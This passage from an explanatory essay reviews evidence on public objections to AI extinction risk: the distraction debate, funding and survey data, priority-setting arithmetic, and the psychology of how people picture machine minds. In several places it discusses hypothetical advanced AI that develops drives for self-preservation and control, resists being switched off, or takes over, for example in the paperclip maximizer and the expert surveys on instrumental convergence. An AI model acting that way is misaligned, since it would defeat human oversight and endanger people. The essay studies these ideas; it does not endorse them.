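They doubt both premises. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | Main reply |
| --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry |
| Executives dominate | They have long had influence in many industries, and usually play risks down |
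| Companies talk about the future | They also respond to present harms, as when Google withdrew an image generator that gave biased results |
| Politicians look to the future | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

Swoboda and colleagues reject the conclusion of the argument they present, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so critics of existential risk might have built a stronger version. Their first reply is open to question. ChatGPT probably explains most of the jump in generative AI funding, which grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what others might do with advanced AI, so fear of AI has sometimes led directly to more AI development.

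Their reply to the second premise is better. Attention isn't always zero-sum, because someone who starts reading about one danger from AI may go on to read about others. They concede some trade-offs. A team that spends a month removing biased material from training data can't spend that month on a problem that might matter for extinction.

AI companies may still benefit from talk of extinction. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* notes that Altman suggested government licences for trusted developers, and that Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat". Large companies can afford the paperwork that licensing requires, while small competitors often can't. That is a good reason to examine any licensing scheme a large company proposes, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, just as burglary is a real danger even though alarm companies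 benefit from fear of it. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, similarly recommend keeping the assessment of particular risks separate from the politics of risk.

### Does reading about extinction change what people worry about?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the Distraction Argument directly. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in one style so that the items would differ only in subject.

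Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how ratings changed among people who had read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
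| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the results in bold were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and is the one real hint of distraction, but it didn't reappear in Study 3, which was larger. In that study, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely.

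This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But people rated each danger separately, so they could give every danger a high rating, while a parliament with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

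In an October 2025 test, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues made 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall.

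Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand action on AI and accept that extinction is a real risk, so they weren't trying to belittle it. They suggest that extinction messages persuade fewer people because people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The test measures which messages persuade people, not which dangers are greatest. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down the average, as happened with mental health. Still, extinction loses to jobs and children whenever people have to choose, so it seems unlikely to draw public attention away from them.

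### Budgets and lawmakers' time

There is much less evidence on institutions, and most of it dates from the first months after the 2023 statement. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk. That looks more like existential risk crowding out present harms, though the organizers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with problems like bias. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

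Some funders gave more to work on present harms after extinction from AI had become a popular topic. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, also got a larger yearly sum than before. A few grants can't show what these groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse in funding.

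News coverage doesn't neglect present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists put more emphasis than researchers on tangible effects such as misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental damage. Settling the question would require following the same funders and legislatures for several years to see what they cut when they took up existential risk.

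### What worries AI researchers

People often cite AI researchers' opinions as evidence that extinction gets too much attention, especially the University College London survey in which only about 3% of answers to an open question named existential risk as the greatest worry. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed the survey to almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

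The answers were so varied that every worry got a small share. The team sorted them into about 50 categories, and even the largest got only about a tenth of the answers. Bias got 4.5%, privacy 4.0% and damage to the environment 1.3%. The 3% for extinction therefore doesn't show that researchers dismiss it, any more than the other figures show that they hardly care about privacy or the environment.

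The shares also depend on how finely the coders divided the answers. They counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment". Together these five categories come to at most 12%, since one answer could count in several, and some of those answers had nothing to do with extinction. The four categories about how people use AI come to nearly 25%. So researchers' first thoughts were about misuse and overuse about twice as often, rather than eight times as often.

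O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction suggests the idea to them and treats them as prophets, and that an open question like theirs avoids both problems. However, the researchers answered more than two years ago. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable, and they were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%). The answers might be different now if more researchers think AGI is inevitable.

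### The Argument from Human Frailty

Many researchers who worry about misuse think that the danger comes from people rather than machines. Swoboda and colleagues turn this into the Argument from Human Frailty, where "frailty" covers ignorance and carelessness as well as malice:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
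3. So people can reduce the risk that way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If people can reduce the risk that way and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.
6. So there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues object most strongly to premise 5, because people may have to study how a takeover could happen before they can know which frailties matter. They also suggest that premise 1 might be false, because several research groups could each act sensibly and still publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty. But if every possible mistake counts as frailty, the premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance about AI. People may also be unable to overcome their frailties well enough,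 which matters more if they get only one chance.

Aviation history shows why general carefulness may not be enough. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. The engineers had tested the cabin, but they didn't understand how quickly repeated changes in pressure would weaken the metal. Investigators found the fault by putting a whole fuselage in a water tank and raising and lowering the pressure until it burst. Research into this kind of failure would have helped more than better conduct by the engineers. Similarly, a developer with excellent intentions could build a misaligned system if nobody knew how to check its goals.

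The argument is right that much useful work doesn't depend on which danger worries people most. Whistleblower protection, for example, helps whether a company is hiding a biased product or a system that tries to escape. But the argument only partly supports the lay objection, because it explains where the danger comes from without showing that the danger is small.

### Setting priorities

Whether to put present harms first depends on how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, and how much difference extra effort would make. People on both sides often leave out the last factor, but money spent on even a huge danger is poorly spent if nobody can do anything about it.

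Suppose a donor has $10 million. Charities that hand out mosquito nets can save a life for something like $5,000, so the money would save about 2,000 people from malaria. If AI has a probability p of killing all eight billion people, and the same money would reduce that probability by a fraction f, it would save on average

p × f × 8,000,000,000

lives. The table shows how large f has to be to match the mosquito nets.

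| Chance that AI kills everyone | Reduction needed to save 2,000 lives on average |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 part in 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 4,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 4 |

Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 5% should prefer safety research to bed nets even if the research would reduce that risk only a tiny amount, while someone who thinks the risk is one in a million should almost certainly buy the nets. But even at 5%, the nets are better if the research achieves nothing, and much better if it helps a company build dangerous systems sooner, so the objection can be right even if the risk is real. Thorstad adds that doubts about the arguments for AI risk make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

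Some people reply that extinction would also prevent countless future lives, which could outweigh everything else. Thorstad has argued that this reasoning works less well for pessimists. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = (1 − r)/r,

which is four if r is 20% and 99 if r is 1%. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by one percentage point and later risks stay the same. In the dangerous world, that adds about five years to humanity's expected future. In the safer one, it adds a century. Saving humanity from AI is worth less if something else will probably destroy it soon afterwards. The result changes if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer, but Thorstad finds the arguments for expecting this unconvincing. The comparison with mosquito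 nets counted only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any of this.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) also questions how urgent the risk is. It points out that war and climate change are already under way, and argues that if the people who signed the extinction statement thought the next AI systems might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres. That is a fair challenge to the executives who signed, but a danger some years away can still be urgent if preparing for it takes longer than that.

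Researchers are starting to produce better estimates of what extra effort would achieve. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they take practical steps to reduce the risks. The difference between the two ratings roughly measures how much those steps would help. The experts also put the chance of catastrophic harm from false or misleading information at 12.8% on average, so some of them evidently think that a present harm could grow into a catastrophe.

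The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. That seems right for society as a whole, because eight billion people don't all have to work on the same problem. But each person has to choose what to work on, and the best choice depends partly on what they can do. A lawyer who specializes in housing discrimination can probably achieve more by challenging software that unfairly rejects tenants than by working on superintelligence, even if superintelligence is the larger danger.

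## What do the objections reveal about how people reason about minds?

Some of the nine objections treat a superintelligence like a person, who grows kinder with age or loses motivation when work seems pointless. Others treat it like an appliance, which does what its makers built it to do and stops when unplugged. Psychologists have studied how people form both views, and have looked most directly at the belief that a more intelligent machine would be kinder.

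### From intelligence to goodness

In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered experiments with 3,895 people, mainly in Britain, to test whether people who hear only that a machine is intelligent also expect it to be good.

The experiments used two main designs. In the between-subjects design, each participant read about one agent, either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and learned that experts had found its intelligence to be extremely high or very low. Participants then rated the agent's morality and other qualities from 1 to 7. Because they saw only one version, they couldn't easily guess what the researchers were comparing. Participants rated the highly intelligent agents as more moral, whether the agent was human or artificial.

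In the augmentation design, participants rate an agent of very low intelligence, read about a breakthrough that makes it superhumanly intelligent, and rate it again. The breakthrough is a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI, and nothing else in the story changes. The weakness of this design is that participants may feel their answer ought to change because they are asked the same question twice.

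A high rating for morality can mean that an agent knows what is right or that it cares about doing it, so the later studies measured these separately. Moral competence covered knowing people's moral norms, predicting which actions would turn out badly and explaining why. Moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. These studies also defined "intelligence" for participants as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were, which is very close to Bostrom's use of the word.

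Study 2b (362 participants) combined this split with the augmentation design. The table gives the approximate changes in ratings that its regression estimates imply.

| Rating (1–7) | Tom | OmegaAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Psychologists often measure such changes with *d*, the average change divided by how much the change varies from person to person. They usually call 0.8 a large effect. For moral motivation, *d* was 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. People can reasonably expect a cleverer machine to know more about morality, but these participants also expected it to care more about morality, although they had read only that it was better at achieving its goals.

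Participants trusted OmegaAI about 1.8 points less than Tom before the breakthrough and about equally afterwards, so the larger rise for AI may only reflect its lower starting point. It doesn't mean that people expect machines to end up better than humans. When asked directly in Study 3 how much a rise in intelligence would change an agent's moral motivation, 365 people expected nearly the same increase for the AI (*d* = 0.92) and the human (*d* = 0.89).

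Greater intelligence didn't consistently make AI seem less dangerous. It had no effect on perceived danger in Studies 1a and 2a and didn't reduce it in Study 1b. The danger rating fell slightly in Study 2b (*d* = −0.17), but in Study 3 people expected both danger (*d* = 0.46) and trustworthiness to rise. These expectations are compatible. A trained guard dog, for example, is more trustworthy than a puppy but also more dangerous, because it can do more damage if something goes wrong. Similarly, someone can expect a superintelligence to have better motives than today's chatbots and still be among the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that future AI might threaten human survival.

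### Where the expectation might come from

One possible explanation is the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one of a person's traits improves our impression of the rest. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a lecturer who had a foreign accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Students who saw the warm version liked his accent and appearance more, although these were the same in both versions. If the effect extends to AI, people who are impressed by its intelligence will think better of its other traits, including its morals.

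Myers and Everett argue that a halo effect can't be the whole explanation, partly because a halo should work equally well in both directions. In Study 1b, making an agent more moral raised its intelligence rating by more than making it more intelligent raised its morality rating. But this asymmetry appeared only for the human. The estimates imply that greater intelligence raised OmegaAI's morality rating by about 1.1 points and greater morality raised its intelligence rating by about 1.0, which is close to what a halo would produce. Their stronger evidence is that intelligence raised ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation, and that it did not make AI seem clearly safer, which a halo should have done.

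Outside the laboratory, warmth and competence don't always move together either. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analysed the metaphors that members of the public chose for AI, such as a friend, a search engine or a thief. Over the study period, the warmth implied by these metaphors rose 41%, while the implied competence fell 8%. Growing respect for AI's abilities apparently wasn't why people warmed to it. Perhaps they were getting used to talking to it.

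The halo effect might explain why people expect a superintelligence to be kind, but not why they expect it to despair or break itself, since neither is admirable. It also doesn't explain the claim that AI is only a program, which people make when they aren't impressed by it.

A second explanation starts from how people compare minds in general. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the mental capacities of 13 characters, including humans, animals and a robot. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a later study of how people feel about eating a moving robot made of gelatin, summarizes what they found. People's judgements varied along two main dimensions. *Experience* covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and *agency* covers capacities such as self-control and morality. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*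 (2026) gives three examples:

| Character | Agency | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical adult | High | High |
| Dog | Low | High |
| Robot | Moderate | Low |

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that other researchers have found as few as one dimension or as many as three.

Morality is part of agency here. If people group self-control, planning and telling right from wrong together, they will tend to assume that a machine with more of one has more of the others. This fits the large rise in moral competence very well. It fits the rise in moral motivation less well, because agency in this sense makes people responsible for their actions without necessarily motivating them to act morally, as with a calculating murderer.

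The same two dimensions can explain why other people think AI is harmless. Robots score especially low on experience, so someone who thinks wanting requires feeling will conclude that robots can't want anything. Chatbots seem to score about as low as robots on experience, but higher on agency. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

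A third explanation is *anthropomorphism*, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that aren't human. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people do this because they know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and use that knowledge to fill gaps. They do it more when they badly want to predict what something will do, or when they are lonely. People are likely to anthropomorphize a superintelligence because nobody has met one, they want to know how it would behave, and the closest example they have is a very clever person.

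This explains the objections about kindness and despair equally well. Wise people are often gentle, and a person who had to make paperclips forever would soon question the purpose. But in two of the studies by Myers and Everett, intelligence raised perceived morality more for AI than for humans, which shouldn't happen if people were only copying their beliefs about humans. One possible explanation, which the experiments didn't test, is that people assume even an unintelligent human has some decency, but begin to think of a machine as a person only when it becomes intelligent.

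People can also be nudged into seeing AI as more humanlike. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) divided 470 Americans into four groups. Three groups watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 to 2.76, while the other two videos made no difference. Stone found that news stories in humanlike or computational language had no effect, but a news story may influence people less than a video does.

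Using the human mind as a template for AI is sometimes reasonable. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* observes that people can often predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. The template is most likely to fail when a machine's training and a person's upbringing would lead to different behaviour, and a bid for power could easily be such a case.

### Which machines seem to have feelings

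Survey results differ on how many people think chatbots are conscious. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds of people in one study thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 825 US adults in May 2024 how likely it was that any AI system could already have experiences, and the median answer was 5%. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people gave chatbots an average of 4.60 for cognitive capacities but only 1.75 for emotional ones. Much of the difference is probably due to wording. Someone who thinks ChatGPT may have some slight experience counts towards the two-thirds, but would also give a low rating or a low probability.

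The cues people use to judge whether an AI has a mind aren't a good guide to danger. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's apparent knowledge mattered less to people than whether it reflected on itself and expressed emotion. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* adds that phrases like "I might be wrong" make a chatbot seem more conscious. People relying on these cues would see less of a mind in a system that solved a famous mathematical problem without comment than in one that apologized for an arithmetic error.

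Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and only 14% disagreed. Most of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among 582 AI researchers, no majority thought it was necessary for any of the tasks listed. Someone who believes that danger and high ability both depend on experience has a reason not to worry about a machine that has none. On the objection about kindness, neither group had a settled view on whether an AI with subjective experience would treat humanity more morally.

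Attributing a mind to AI doesn't automatically make people trust it, either. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people could revise their decisions after advice from a language model. Participants who thought the model was intelligent took its advice much more often, while those who thought it had experiences took it less often. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants who had seen the tool video trusted a model's answers more than those who had seen the companion video. People who say that AI is just a tool may therefore be quite willing to rely on it.

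### Tools and agents

AI experts are divided along similar lines. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

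Someone who sees AI as a tool can base several objections on that one view. If AI has no goals, it has no reason to seek power or to resist being switched off. This may be why refuting just one of these objections often feels unsatisfying to both sides.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. Sixty-three percent of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew little about it were more likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

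A more striking comparison has the same problem. Only 15% of experts who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But about 25 people knew the term that well, so 15% is roughly four people. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who hardly ever agreed with the statement and presumably knew the term, so they could account for much of the gap.

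The objections themselves can be sorted by the kind of machine they seem to have in mind.

| Objection | What the everyday version assumes |
| --- | --- |
| It would be kinder | A conscience that develops with understanding |
| It would see no point in going on | A need for meaning, and a capacity for despair |
| It wouldn't bother with people, as people ignore ants | Human priorities, on a larger scale |
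| It feels nothing, so it is harmless | No mind, and therefore no goals |
| People program it and could switch it off | No mind, only a tool that follows instructions and takes no notice of its switch |

The objection that nobody gave AI a wish for power falls between these groups. People who raise it accept that a machine might want things, but assume that wants come only from evolution or from a programmer. Three other claims don't require any particular view of machine minds: that it is too early to worry, that people will merge with AI, and that present harms come first.

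Some people combine the two pictures, though it is unclear whether the same people hold objections from both groups. One respondent in the Rethink Priorities survey wrote that AI systems "are computers and work off programs" and, in the same sentence, that they were "constantly growing in knowledge". *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) studied people with emotional attachments to AI. About 40% spoke of it as having its own consciousness, and many of those conversations also included an acknowledgement that it was a data-driven program. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs and goals to AI systems even though they agree that the systems don't have them.

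These findings concern current chatbots, and nobody seems to have measured whether people who expect a superintelligence to be kind also say it would be only a program. In Field's survey of experts, 37% agreed that future AI would be a tool without goals and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge. The published results don't show whether any expert agreed with both, and because the percentages add up to less than 100%, it is possible that none did.

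Someone who calls AI both a tool and a wise being contradicts themselves only if they mean the same machine. They might think that today's chatbots are tools and that a superintelligence would be something else. To test whether people hold both views of the same machine, researchers could describe one future system in detail, ask each participant about its feelings, goals and morals, and vary the order of the questions. If people called the system a tool after first thinking about shutting it down, but a wise being after first thinking about its intelligence, that would be good evidence that they switch between the two views.

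Researchers would also have to find out how seriously people meant their answers. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" might have. They might be giving the answer that seems expected, showing loyalty to a group of enthusiasts, or enjoying a game of make-believe. Others half believe it, and a few are deluded. A remark such as "it would be too clever to hurt us" could have just as many meanings, and people sometimes say such things only to end an uncomfortable conversation.

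### Imagining a villain

People who worry about AI can make the same mistakes. LeCun and Zador think worried people imagine a machine with the ambitions of a dominant ape, and they are sometimes right. The 59% who told Dreksler and colleagues that an AI with experiences would be more dangerous may have been thinking of resentment or cruelty. The standard argument for AI risk requires neither, so someone who would stop worrying on learning that AI had no feelings was not worried because of that argument.

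The studies by Myers and Everett suggest why people imagine a dangerous AI as a villain. People who expected a rise in intelligence to improve an agent's moral motivation tended to expect less danger from it, while expected moral competence made no clear difference. So people seem to judge danger largely by whether they think an agent means well. That works reasonably well with neighbours and strangers, but badly with the paperclip maximizer, which would turn people into paperclips without meaning them any harm. Optimists can miss this danger because they see no malice in the machine and feel safe, and pessimists can miss it because they feel threatened and assume the machine is malicious.

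Experts, too, may hold beliefs about AI minds without knowing the usual arguments for them. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would "spontaneously emerge" in advanced AI, but 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the best-known argument for expecting this, or had only heard of it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of the experts held the belief without being familiar with the argument by name. Some may have worked out the idea for themselves, and others may have absorbed it from films, as sceptics often suspect.

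Some evidence suggests that many people find it easier to believe in a disaster nobody intended than in one caused by a hostile agent. When the research project AI Impacts tested ten arguments for AI risk on the public, the ones that raised people's risk estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. Arguments about hostile or competing new agents raised them less.

### What a psychological explanation can't settle

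Even if psychologists proved that people expect a superintelligence to be kind only because of a halo effect, it could still turn out to be kind. A man may believe a bridge is unsafe only because he is afraid of heights, but whether it will hold depends on the steel. Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is what philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*.

A psychological cause can still show that a belief is poor evidence. Let K be the claim that a superintelligence would be kind, and E the fact that most people expect it to be. Bayes' rule gives

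odds of K after learning E = odds of K before × P(E | K) / P(E | not K).

If people would be equally likely to expect kindness whether or not the expectation was true, their agreement is not evidence either way. Someone who had given kindness a 30% chance should stay at 30%, rather than fall to zero. If people are slightly sensitive to the truth, with an 80% chance of expecting kindness if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 4 to 7, and the probability rises from 30% to about 36%. In both cases, the psychology only affects how much weight to give the intuition.

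It also has no bearing on arguments that don't use the intuition. Anyone can examine the premises of the argument from moral realism and internalism, whatever first drew them to its conclusion. Comparative advantage doesn't depend on a machine thinking like a human, and wireheading requires only an agent that values its reward signal. These scholarly versions should be judged on their own merits, even if many people who give the everyday versions are picturing a wise person or a simple appliance.

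Each side in the debate has a psychological explanation for the other's views, such as projected ambition or wishful thinking. Both sides could be right about most of their opponents, but that wouldn't change the size of the risk.

### Do answers change minds?

The reasons people give may not be the ones that persuaded them. In the 1977 experiment, many of the students who disliked the cold lecturer thought his accent had put them off, when his coldness had actually made the accent irritating. Rethink Priorities gives a similar warning about its own survey, and adds that a person's view may be over-determined, meaning that it rests on several reasons and would survive the loss of any one. For example, someone may accept that nobody programs a neural network line by line, but still dismiss the risk because they think an AI can always be switched off.

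If people's stated reasons played no part in their beliefs, arguments would hardly ever change their minds. The evidence on AI risk is thin and rather discouraging. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

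That is close to nothing. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap of 100 people to 75 or larger would turn up about one time in 15. A control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, ranked third from last in raising estimates but was among the three that people found most compelling. The argument from expert opinion ranked last in raising estimates. One reader suggested that it may have pulled estimates down by mentioning a 5% chance of extinction, which was lower than many participants' own estimates (the average was 24%).

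The first of the four polls listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Seeing an objection seems to have mattered more than the argument above it, even to people who said they found the argument fairly compelling. The sample is small, but the result hints that a list of objections can persuade people before anyone has checked whether the objections are any good.

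A live event had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk, where Soares argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and Kestin raised common objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of existential risk if companies could proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

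| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they weren't typical sceptics. There was no comparison group, nobody checked whether the change lasted, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. Newcomers and people who already knew the subject started with similar estimates, but the newcomers ended up with higher ones. They may have learned something important or been easier to impress, and we can't tell which from the survey.

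Experts in the survey by Field barely changed their views either. Each read one of four short texts, ranging from Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem to a news article that didn't mention extinction. The differences between the texts' effects were too small to be significant, and only 87 of the 111 experts reached the final part of the survey.

Research on conspiracy theories is more encouraging. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why conversations with an AI system reduce belief in these theories. When the AI stuck to relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, belief fell by about 12 points on average, about as much as in the standard version, where it tried to persuade. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. The AI did much worse when it had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument.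 Even beliefs that people hold for psychological reasons can therefore respond to evidence.

The comparison with AI risk is imperfect, because there are established facts about who planned a terrorist attack and none about how a superintelligence would treat people. Facts should work best against objections that rest on a mistake about present technology, such as the claim that AI does only what its programmers tell it to do. No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether people who make this claim become more worried, or just choose a different objection, after learning how developers train a neural network.
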